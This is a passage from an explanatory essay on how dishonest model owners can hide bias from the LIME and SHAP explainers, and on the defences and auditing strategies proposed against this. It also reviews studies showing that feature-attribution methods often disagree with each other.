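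Adding a second decoy made the attack on SHAP less effective, which the researchers attribute to completeness. The two decoys affected the output only jointly, so SHAP split the credit between them. For example, if a single decoy gets 0.5 and race gets 0.3, race ranks second. If two decoys split the 0.5 equally, each gets 0.25 and race ranks first, although its attribution is still 0.3.

A wrapped model is supposed to discriminate against real people exactly as the original does, but the last row of the table shows that the versions built to fool SHAP did not. Slack and colleagues call them slightly less effective, though in Communities and Crime a quarter of the predictions on real places differed from the biased model's. The detector had mistaken those places for probes and passed them to the innocuous model. It probably misclassified others too, because a decoy unrelated to race will often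 lead to the same prediction as race by chance. If the two agree half the time, a 25 percent mismatch means that the detector misclassified about half the real places. For those places the explanation was roughly right, since the model did base its predictions on the decoy.

Hiding the bias from the explainer can mean discriminating less, which the success rates don't measure. A detector that classified every record as a probe would remove race from all the explanations, but the model would no longer discriminate against anyone. The 100 percent success rate against SHAP in Communities and Crime therefore overstates what the owner gains. LIME's results don't have this problem, because the wrapped model in those tests made the same prediction as the biased one on every real test record.

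### How well the detector has to work

Slack and colleagues also built COMPAS detectors of varying quality and counted how often race ranked first in the explanations. They measured quality by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the probes and rarely flags real records. When the detector was poor, the attack failed and both explainers ranked race first.

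Race stayed first in LIME's explanations until the detector's F1 score approached 0.8, then quickly lost that place. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector removed race from first place completely. This difference is probably due in part to how the tools make probes. LIME-style probes have noise in every column, which makes them easy to detect. Some of the probes that KernelSHAP weights most heavily keep almost all of the person's own values, so they look most like a real record. Any probe that the detector mistakes for a real record goes to the biased model, which restores some of the importance assigned to race.

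In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues at the University of Michigan repeated the COMPAS experiment and described their results as "near identical" to the original ones. The attack on LIME became sharply more effective above an F1 score of 0.75, while the attack on SHAP improved gradually from about 0.5. They mostly reused Slack and colleagues' published code, on the same data, so the replication confirms that the code produces the published result. It is weaker evidence that the attack would work equally well on other data or in another implementation. Chauhan and colleagues also proposed a defence that combines the two explainers.

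An auditor who uses a second explainer may catch a biased model built to fool the first. The models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing the first explainer's settings offers much less protection. When the researchers varied how LIME weights its probes and measures distance, or how many background records SHAP uses, the attack worked just as well. Replacing SHAP's background data with a baseline of zeros made the attack more effective. The researchers did not report testing a model designed to fool both explainers at once.

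### What an auditor could do instead

The attack requires a dishonest model owner and an auditor who looks only at explanations. Assuming such an auditor is hard to justify for the models in this experiment. Race is one of their inputs, so an auditor must already have a defendant's record, including race, to explain the score with LIME or SHAP. The auditor could instead run the model once on each real record and compare the scores by race. That takes about 600 runs for the COMPAS test set, whereas LIME can use thousands of runs to explain one person's score.

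The comparison would expose these models. The biased models have a demographic parity ratio of 0, meaning one group never gets the favourable outcome. The wrapped versions built against LIME made the same predictions as the biased models on every real test record, so their ratio is also 0. The version built against SHAP on COMPAS matched the biased model 91 percent of the time. If the mismatches fell evenly on both groups, it would label 91 percent of black defendants high risk and 9 percent of everyone else. The wrapper can't hide this gap because the comparison uses real records, and the model has to discriminate on real records to be useful to its owner.

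Journalists had already made such a comparison without access to a model. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), reporters obtained scores from the commercial tool COMPAS through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45 percent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent) as medium or high risk.

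An auditor must also check that the outcomes come from the model in use. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyses a company that passes an outcome audit and then deploys a different model, which agrees with the audited one only on the cases the auditor checked. Comparing decisions made after deployment would solve this problem.

Slack and colleagues therefore showed that an explanation that shows no bias is not evidence of fairness when the model's owner has a motive to deceive. On COMPAS, LIME gave race no special importance in a model that judged people only by race, and an auditor would expect much the same explanation from a model that really ignored race. The researchers did not test the explanations on human auditors, so they did not show that a regulator would approve a racist model, but the law students tested by Lakkaraju and Bastani mostly trusted a biased model when its explanation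 left out race and gender. An explanation that does name race still gives an auditor good reason to investigate, since a dishonest owner is unlikely to build a model that looks more biased than it is.

When a model uses many features, it is harder to tell from outcomes which ones it relies on. ProPublica found that 63 percent of the black defendants with a medium or high COMPAS score reoffended, against 59 percent of the white defendants, so a higher score meant about the same thing for both groups. The rate of false alarms did differ between the groups, but that alone did not show whether the software relied on race or on things that vary with race.

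An auditor who compares outcomes first, as the objection to Slack and colleagues recommends, can still depend on an explainer. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an auditor who finds a gap in outcomes. The company replies that the model does not use the sensitive feature and that the gap comes from other features that are acceptable grounds for a decision. A decision based on physical strength, for example, will correlate with sex even if the model never considers sex. To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features. The company is not allowed to deploy the model if the sensitive feature accounts for a large share of the gap, but can argue for approval if the share is small. The paper then shows how the company can tamper with this step through its choice of background data.

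The auditor can still check SHAP's attributions against the gap in outcomes between groups. When SHAP compares one group with another, completeness makes the averaged attributions add up to the difference in average outcomes. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) uses this property to chart how much each feature contributes to a gap. Manipulation can shift attribution from race to a decoy, but it can't remove the total. If the decoy is unrelated to race, the explanation is inconsistent, because a feature distributed equally in both groups can't make their outcomes differ. The artificial decoys in the COMPAS and Communities and Crime experiments would fail this check. The company could more plausibly blame a feature that does differ between the groups, and the auditor would then need other evidence.

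People who want to challenge a decision about themselves are in a much weaker position than a regulator. A woman refused a loan has only her own record and one outcome, so she has nothing to compare them with. She could ask the lender to run her record again with only her race changed, but a wrapped model may classify the edited record as a probe. In the worked example, changing only the first person's race leaves the score at 1 because $c$ is still 1.

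She might ask for a counterfactual explanation instead, which describes a small change to her record that would have produced a different decision. Owners can manipulate these too, though by a different method. In one test on the Communities and Crime dataset, Slack and colleagues trained a model that would look fair to an auditor, because the average change needed, measured as a distance between records, was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for everyone else. When they made a small, deliberately chosen alteration to the records of the unprotected group, the average change that group needed fell to 1.8. An owner who knew the alteration could let favoured applicants gain approval with a change about 20 times smaller.

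## Attempts to repair the methods and what they cost (2019–2026)

The scaffolding attack needs a detector that can tell an explainer's probes from real records. Researchers responded by making probes more realistic, checking whether a model treats probes differently from real records, and combining explainers with different weaknesses. Two groups tested their repairs against a model owner who knew how they worked. Both repairs still helped on the COMPAS dataset, but they rarely ranked the sensitive feature first on the Communities and Crime dataset.

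Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers and listed 21 defences, five of them aimed at the scaffolding attack. Most of the others protect explanations of image classifiers against small changes to the image, often by training the network so that its explanations stay steady. Such training helps an honest developer, but an auditor can't count on a dishonest owner to do it and has to repair the explainer instead.

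### More realistic probes

If the detector can't distinguish probes from real records, the wrapped model has to score both the same way, and the explanation will reveal the bias. The surest way to get realistic probes is to use real records and fit LIME's linear model to the training cases most similar to the applicant. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes such a method and warns that it may approximate the model badly where there are few training cases. In a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants and 25 columns, few applicants have close neighbours.

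Most repairs therefore generate artificial records that resemble real ones. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The first generates records, and the second classifies records as real or artificial, as the owner's detector does. To keep the artificial records close to the person whose prediction LIME is explaining, they gave the first network that person's categorical values. They also tried using the second network to filter out unconvincing records.

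They first ran the original attack, whose detector had learned to recognise ordinary LIME probes. Then they gave the attacker full access to the generator, so the detector could train on the new kind of probe. The table shows how often the explanation ranked the sensitive feature first.

| | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME, either attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
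| Generator and filter, original attack | 99.9% | 60.8% | 7.0% |
| Generator and filter, informed attack | 84.3% | 28.8% | 6.2% |
| Generator alone, informed attack | 82.7% | 16.8% | 0.6% |

The repair still works against an informed attacker on COMPAS, but it loses more than half its effect on German Credit. On Communities and Crime, it almost never ranks the sensitive feature first, though with the filter that feature is among the top ten of 100 in 83 percent of explanations, compared with 9 percent for ordinary LIME. Without the filter, Saito and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary LIME against the informed attacker in two of the nine comparisons they report, although they describe its accuracy as higher than LIME's.

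They also checked whether the new probes made explanations worse, by taking records that match the explained one on the features LIME names and measuring the share that get the same prediction from the model. The generator raised this share by about two percentage points on one dataset and three on another, and lowered it by about two on the third.

In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tested three kinds of data generator with both LIME and SHAP. The first was a neural network that compresses records and reconstructs them with random variation, the second drew records from bell curves fitted to the data, and the third used a forest of random trees. Assuming that an attacker would also adopt better generators, they trained detectors on each generator's output and tested those detectors against the different versions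 of the explainers.

The forest and bell-curve generators made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think this is because many columns in that dataset are shares of a whole, such as the percentages of different ethnic groups, and must add up to 100. A generator that learns each share only approximately may produce a town whose shares add up to 110 percent, and a detector can learn to spot that. The compressing network made LIME less robust than before, which they attribute to poorly chosen settings. An auditor would have to try several generators and could find out which one works only by staging attacks against each.

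Using a generator to create artificial data helped SHAP less than LIME. LIME can use complete artificial records, but SHAP has to insert generated values into the record of the person whose prediction it is explaining, which can still produce impossible combinations. Generating those values from similar records reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The most robust explainer in these tests was IME, an older method that needed no repair. It also estimates Shapley values, but it averages differences in the model's output directly instead of fitting a regression. IME is slow, although preliminary results suggest that the forest generator can cut the number of samples it needs by 30 to 50 percent.

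Better generators have two other drawbacks. The repaired LIME gave considerably different explanations from the original on honest models, while the changes to SHAP and IME were negligible. An auditor also needs good data to train a generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja propose a legal right of access to the training data of sensitive models. But if the data come from the owner, the audit again depends on the owner's honesty. Laberge and colleagues showed that a company can manipulate SHAP by choosing which real records to supply as background data. Baniecki and Biecek pair none of the 21 defences with that attack.

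Three other defences in their survey also change the probes. One takes SHAP's background data from people similar to the applicant. Another replaces absent features with "knockoffs", artificial values that preserve the relationships among features. The third lets users state which combinations LIME may not create. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, note that this third method requires an expert to write the rules and works only on discrete data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes many more LIME variants that change the sampling, for example by concentrating on points near the boundary between two predictions. These variants generally aim to make explanations more interpretable and reliable, which doesn't require them to withstand a dishonest owner.

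### Conditional SHAP

SHAP can avoid impossible mixtures altogether if it fills in absent features only with values that go with the known ones. The two rules for scoring a group $S$ of known features are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ is the person's own values for the features in $S$ and $X_{\bar S}$ is the values filled in for the rest. Interventional SHAP, on the left, draws those values from everyone. Conditional SHAP, on the right, draws them only from people who share the known values.

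Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that conditional SHAP gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs, because it uses only their outputs on those inputs. If a wrapped model's detector is perfect, the wrapped model agrees with the biased model inside it on real records, so both would get the same explanation. Even an owner who knew about the defence could change the explanation only by changing how the model scores real people.

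They demonstrated the difference on census records, using a neural network that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex, and the new network still made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. It could do this because other columns, such as those describing family role, may reveal a person's sex. Interventional SHAP's average attribution for sex fell to zero after retraining, while conditional SHAP explained both networks in much the same way.

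In another test, Frye and colleagues generated records with 20 features that normally rise and fall together, then made 1 percent of the records outliers by reversing their first five features. A model learned to identify the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the largest attributions. Interventional SHAP failed to do so for a quarter of outliers when the data contained very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Interventional SHAP failed mainly because it mixes values from different records, which breaks the pattern among the features and creates new outliers.

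The guarantee against deception depends on knowing the true conditional distribution, which is rarely possible. To score a group of ten known features, SHAP needs records of people who match the applicant on all ten, and there may be none. Frye and colleagues propose either training a generator to supply the missing values or training a second model to estimate $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ directly. If the generator makes errors, a detector could again be able to tell its samples from real data.

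Sundararajan and Najmi show that if the calculation uses only matching records from the data, it can give every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. This happens when each of an applicant's values is unique, as may well be the case for income measured to the cent. Once any feature is known, the applicant is the only match, so the first feature added accounts for the whole difference between her score and the average. Each feature comes first equally often, so averaging over all orders gives them equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a dataset is enough to produce this result. Counting people with similar values as matches avoids it, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

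### Crediting a feature the model never uses

Even a perfect calculation of conditional SHAP has a cost. Suppose a model's output equals feature $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model ignores. Each feature is 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half. For a person with both at 1, the two rules give these scores:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
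| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Interventional SHAP fills in $x_1$ from the whole population, so the average output stays at 0.5. Conditional SHAP uses only people with $x_2=1$, all of whom also have $x_1=1$, so the output is 1.

Under the interventional rule, adding $x_1$ raises the score by 0.5 in either order and adding $x_2$ never changes it, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first raises the score by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. Both pairs add up to 0.5, as completeness requires, but conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses.

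Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue that the interventional rule is correct. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. To find an input's effect, you set it by hand and leave the others as they would normally be. Setting $x_2$ changes nothing, so its attribution should be 0. This holds even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ always match in the world, because the program receives them as separate inputs and an analyst can change one without the other. On this view, Lundberg and Lee chose the wrong rule in their theory, and the independence assumption they offered as an approximation gave the right one.

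Janzing and colleagues tested both versions on linear models, taking a feature's correct attribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Interventional SHAP came closer on both simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements. But this definition already assumes that an unused feature should receive zero attribution. Linear models also continue in a straight line beyond the data, so impossible inputs do little harm, whereas such inputs easily disrupt the outlier detector used by Frye and colleagues. The choice of model therefore partly explains why each experiment supported its own side.

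Sundararajan and Najmi also object to crediting unused features, and they found the problem in ordinary data. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They warn that this could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model depends on a forbidden feature. They prefer a single baseline, which always gives an unused feature an attribution of zero.

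Frye and colleagues reply that a model's formula can be misleading. Suppose $x_1$ is a neighbourhood code, $x_2$ is race, and the two match perfectly. A lender could switch from using race to using the neighbourhood code without changing the decision for any real applicant. Interventional SHAP would give race 0.5 before the switch and 0 afterwards, while conditional SHAP would give it 0.25 both times.

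These two models give the same output on every real record, so an explainer that considers only realistic inputs can't tell them apart. To find out which feature a model uses, an auditor has to submit a record that combines the race of one group with the neighbourhood code of the other. No such person exists, so a detector can recognise the record and the model's owner can control the answer. Conditional SHAP is protected against this deception because it considers only realistic inputs, but for the same reason it credits features the model doesn't use.

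The choice of rule should depend on what the user wants to know. Interventional SHAP suits a developer who wants to know which inputs are used by a model that was not built to mislead. Conditional SHAP suits an auditor who suspects concealment and is willing to investigate further. Further investigation is needed because a nonzero attribution for race shows that race carries information about the outcome, but not that the model takes race as an input.

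*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a feature's total effect on a prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. If a model uses physical strength but not sex, sex would have no direct effect but could have an indirect one through strength. The method reports both effects, but someone has to specify which features influence which others, and in an audit the company and the auditor may well disagree about that.

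### Detecting a model that treats probes differently

Carmichael and Scheirer keep the explainer's probes unchanged and check the model's outputs on them. An ordinary model usually gives an unrealistic probe about the same score as the most similar real records. A wrapped model scores real records by race and unrealistic probes by a decoy feature, so its scores for the probes often differ from those for similar real records.

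The auditor first collects real records independently of the owner and gets the model's prediction for each. For any probe, the method then finds the nearest real records and sorts them by whether they received the same prediction as the probe. It scores the probe as

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ are typical distances, such as the mean or median, to neighbours with the same prediction and with a different one. Suppose the model labels a probe "low risk". If the nearby low-risk defendants are at a distance of 3 and the high-risk ones at a distance of 1, the score is 0.25, which suggests that the label is out of place. With the distances reversed, it would be 0.75.

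To detect an attack, Carmichael and Scheirer compare the scores of all the probes with those of real records. They measure suspicion by the difference between the areas under the cumulative curves of the two sets of scores. To repair an explanation, they discard probes with unusually low scores and generate replacements until they have enough for the regression.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested the method on the same three datasets, with honest and wrapped models. For SHAP, the measure was at most 0.00 for the honest models and at least 0.12 for the wrapped ones; for LIME, the corresponding figures were 0.11 and 0.12. A single threshold could therefore separate the two groups without error for either explainer, but the margin for LIME is tiny, and they identified the threshold after seeing the results. An auditor with a new dataset would have to set the threshold in advance and could easily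 get it wrong.

On COMPAS with two decoys, the attack lowered the correlation between LIME's ranking of the features and the features the model really used from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair restored it to 0.31. The scoring method worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data, which helps when independent records are expensive to collect.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested the new check against the original attack, in which the model's owner knew nothing about the check. They acknowledge not considering an owner who deceives only some of the time, and cite evidence that occasional manipulation is hard to detect. An informed owner could send just enough probes to the innocuous model to push race out of first place while staying under the threshold. These results don't show how much deception that would allow. The auditor also has to submit many artificial records, and they recommend spacing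 out the queries so that the owner doesn't notice the audit.

### Combining explainers

An attack designed for one explainer often fails against another, so combining their results may offer some protection. Baniecki and Biecek describe an early version of this defense for images, which averages the maps from several methods. When an attacker altered a picture to manipulate one method's map, the averaged map changed little.

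Chauhan and colleagues applied the idea to the scaffolding attack in 2025. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME coefficient by its SHAP value. On COMPAS, its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. They conclude that SHLIME is more reliable than either explainer alone.

That conclusion is premature because they tested SHLIME with detectors built to fool LIME or SHAP separately. They say that a fair comparison would need a detector built to fool the combination, and that building one was beyond the scope of their work. They also did not compare the quality of SHLIME's explanations with that of LIME's and SHAP's.

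Multiplication is a questionable way to combine LIME and SHAP attributions. If the attack reduces race's attribution to 0 in LIME's explanation, the product is 0 however large SHAP's attribution is, so fooling one explainer can be enough to hide the feature. The product also loses the direction of an effect. A feature with −0.4 from both explainers gets +0.16, the same as a feature with +0.4 from both. Chauhan and colleagues chose multiplication because they understood SHAP values to lie between 0 and 1, but a feature that lowers a prediction has a negative SHAP value. An auditor would learn more by reading the two explanations side by side and investigating any conflict over race.

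### Reporting uncertainty

LIME and KernelSHAP usually work from a random sample of possible probes, so two runs on the same prediction can give different attributions. *OptiLIME* identifies this sampling as the main source of LIME's instability. In 2021, Slack and colleagues introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each attribution a range of plausible values instead of a single number. A wide range means the explainer needs more probes before anyone relies on its ranking of the features.

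A range of this kind measures how much the attribution might change if the explainer drew more probes from the same source, so an auditor can't use it to detect that the source is misleading. A wrapped model returns the decoy's output for nearly every LIME probe, so more probes would only narrow the ranges around the same false attributions. Four times as many probes typically shrink a range by about half, which would make the false explanation look more certain.

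## How often explainers disagree (2021–2026)

Explainers can contradict each other even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. For the same prediction, they may select different features, rank them differently, or disagree on whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. This is called the disagreement problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw LIME and SHAP conflict on a toy network in 2018. From 2021 on, researchers measured how often explainers disagree on larger models and asked data scientists how they deal with it.

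### Rankings of words

An early comparison grew out of a dispute about attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts in some language models. Some researchers had dismissed attention weights as explanations because they correlated poorly with other methods' rankings, while others had defended new versions of attention because they correlated better. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked whether the other methods agreed with each other enough to serve as a standard.

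Neely and colleagues compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP for neural networks. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. They applied these methods to a BiLSTM, a fairly small network that reads a text in both directions, and to DistilBERT, a compact transformer. In two of the five tasks, the model judged whether a film review was positive. In the other three, it compared two pieces of text, for instance to decide whether one contradicted the other. For 500 test examples per task, they ranked all the words by importance under each method and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

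The average correlation was 0.27, which means that two methods put a pair of words in the same order about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The average was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and only 0.11 for DistilBERT. On one set of film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a correlation of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT, so agreement on a simple model is a poor guide to agreement on a complex one. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP averaged only 0.28, although both approximate Shapley values.

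These figures may exaggerate the practical problem. Kendall's τ gives every pair of words equal weight, and most sentences contain many words that hardly affect the prediction. Two methods could agree on the three words that matter and still get a low score because they order the other twenty differently.

Neely and colleagues argued that a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. They also argued that correlation only shows whether two rankings are similar, unless someone knows the correct ranking. They recommended that researchers stop grading explainers by agreement, but did not conclude that the methods were bad. By the same reasoning, agreement between two explainers doesn't make either one trustworthy, since both may be wrong.

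### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, released as a preprint in February 2022 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and mailing lists, whose members have a particular interest in these tools, so the figures probably overstate how often an ordinary user compares them.

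The interviewees typically looked at the top five to ten features. Twenty-one of the 25 cared most about which features appeared there. Nineteen also cared about direction, meaning whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, and 18 about the order. Sixteen compared particular features, such as salary and credit score. Almost none compared the attribution values, because 24 considered values from different methods incomparable. For example, a LIME coefficient of 0.3 and a SHAP value of 0.3 are different quantities.

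From these answers Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement. Suppose two explainers rank five features behind an applicant's high risk score, with a plus for features that raise the score and a minus for those that lower it:

| Position | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late payments (+) | Late payments (+) |
| 2 | Debt (+) | Debt (−) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Savings (−) |
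| 4 | Age (+) | Income (−) |
| 5 | Savings (−) | Age (+) |

Four of the measures consider only the top $k$ features, ranked by the size of the attribution without its sign. With $k=4$, and with all five features for the other two measures, the results are:

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that appear in both lists | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 0.50 |
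| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same position and sign | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the positions of chosen features | 0.70 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 0.80 |

Late payments, debt and income appear in both top fours, which gives three out of four for feature agreement. Debt has the same position but opposite signs, income has the same sign but different positions, and only late payments match on both. Spearman's correlation for $n$ features is

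$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two positions. The squared differences here are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the correlation is $1-36/120=0.7$. Of the ten possible pairs, only savings with income and savings with age change order.

The same two explanations therefore score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.80. How often explainers disagree depends heavily on the measure, so a reported percentage means little unless the measure is also given.

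### Six explainers on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which make 15 pairs. For tabular data, they used German Credit and a seven-feature version of COMPAS, where the model predicts whether the commercial tool rated a defendant high or low risk. They increased the number of samples for each explainer until its explanations stopped changing much, so variation from random sampling, which BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were designed to measure, can't account for most of the disagreement.

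With a neural network trained on COMPAS, most of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement looked better, but on COMPAS it is a poor test of whether two explainers agree, because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three, so the measure can't fall below 0.6, and two random sets would average 0.71.

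The gradient-based methods fell into two groups. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed. The split reflects a difference in their formulas, since only the second group multiplies gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features leave more room for different rankings. Their follow-up, which added datasets with up to 128 features, only partly supports this. Overall disagreement did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset. Model complexity also seems to matter. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression,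 which fits what Neely and colleagues found with DistilBERT.

The text model sorted news items by topic. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average item, and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The test is strict because a word ranked fourth in one list and fifth in the other counts as a failure. Random rankings of around 44 words would score about 0.02, so a score just under 0.1 is better than chance but no use to someone who wants to know which word mattered second most. Feature agreement between the plain gradient and gradient times input reached 0.61, against about 0.25 for random lists.

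On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95 percent of their top features. The rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues think much of this contrast may arise because LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions that people had outlined in the photographs, such as a whole dog, while the gradient-based methods ranked single pixels. The 0.90 correlation is therefore weak evidence that LIME and KernelSHAP are interchangeable, especially since they agreed far less on text.

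### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant compared five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the rankings correlated most, so the examples should have shown less conflict than usual. In 68 percent of their answers, participants still said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

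The researchers then asked which explanation participants would rely on. In 38 percent of cases, participants answered that it depended. KernelSHAP was the favourite, chosen in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that involved it. People from industry chose it more often (80 percent) than academics did (60 percent). Participants' most common reasons for choosing it were that SHAP suits tabular data and that they knew it better, neither of which concerned the specific explanation they were shown.

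Across all the methods, about a third of the reasons concerned the theory or the paper behind a method, and another third concerned intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because someone who always picks the more plausible explanation may discard the one that reveals a fault, such as the reliance on snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier.

Krishna and colleagues state in their introduction that 86 percent of the participants either used ad hoc rules to resolve disagreements or were unsure how to resolve them. This figure, the study's best known, is based on 14 of the 25 participants. Twenty of the 25 had used explainers in their work, 19 of those answered the question about disagreement, and 14 had encountered it. Seven of the 14 described personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with good documentation. Five had no answer, and one of them hoped the researchers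 could help find one. The other two would measure how faithful each explanation was.

Twelve of 14 people is enough to show that experienced users lack an agreed procedure, but too few to estimate how common the problem is in the profession. Three of the five people who had not encountered disagreement said they hadn't really paid attention to it, so some conflicts probably go unnoticed.

### Whether faithfulness measures can settle a dispute

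Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness to test which of two conflicting explanations better matches what the model computes. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compared such measures on tabular classification problems and found that they did not agree on which explanations were most faithful.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how this can happen with three common measures. Sufficiency is how far the model's score drops when only the features named in the explanation are kept. A small drop is good, because it means those features were enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness is how far the score drops when those features are removed, and a large drop is good because it means the model needed them.

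Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.1 probability of being positive if it contains none of three words. "Superb" or "wonderful" raises the probability to 0.8, and having both adds nothing more. "Funny" adds a further 0.1 in every case. A review with all three words scores 0.9. One explanation names "superb" and another names "funny":

| Word named | Score with only that word | Drop (sufficiency) | Score without that word | Drop (comprehensiveness) |
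|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Funny | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

"Superb" ranks higher on sufficiency because it nearly supports the prediction by itself. "Funny" ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing "superb" has little effect as long as "wonderful" is there. Both measures are correct about the model, but they rank the explanations in opposite orders.

The third measure, infidelity, tests the attributions as numerical forecasts:

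$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input $x$, $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $s$ is the model's score. The attributions predict how far the score falls when $I$ is subtracted from $x$, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

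They recommend choosing a measure by what the reader is meant to learn from the explanation. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs reasons whose removal would have raised her chances, which is closer to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that a US bank had proposed for selecting such reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices but left others open. Faithfulness measures can therefore settle a dispute only after someone has decided what the explanation is for, and they may not settle it even then.

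### Settings that change both the explanation and the test

Many faithfulness tests delete parts of the input, so their users must choose what to put in the gaps, as users of LIME and KernelSHAP do. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied how this choice affects explanations of a network that maps floodwater in satellite radar images. Their explainer replaces one patch of an image at a time and records how the predicted probability of water changes in the rest of the area the network had marked as water. They kept the network and the basic method fixed and varied the size, shape and overlap of the patches and what replaced them.

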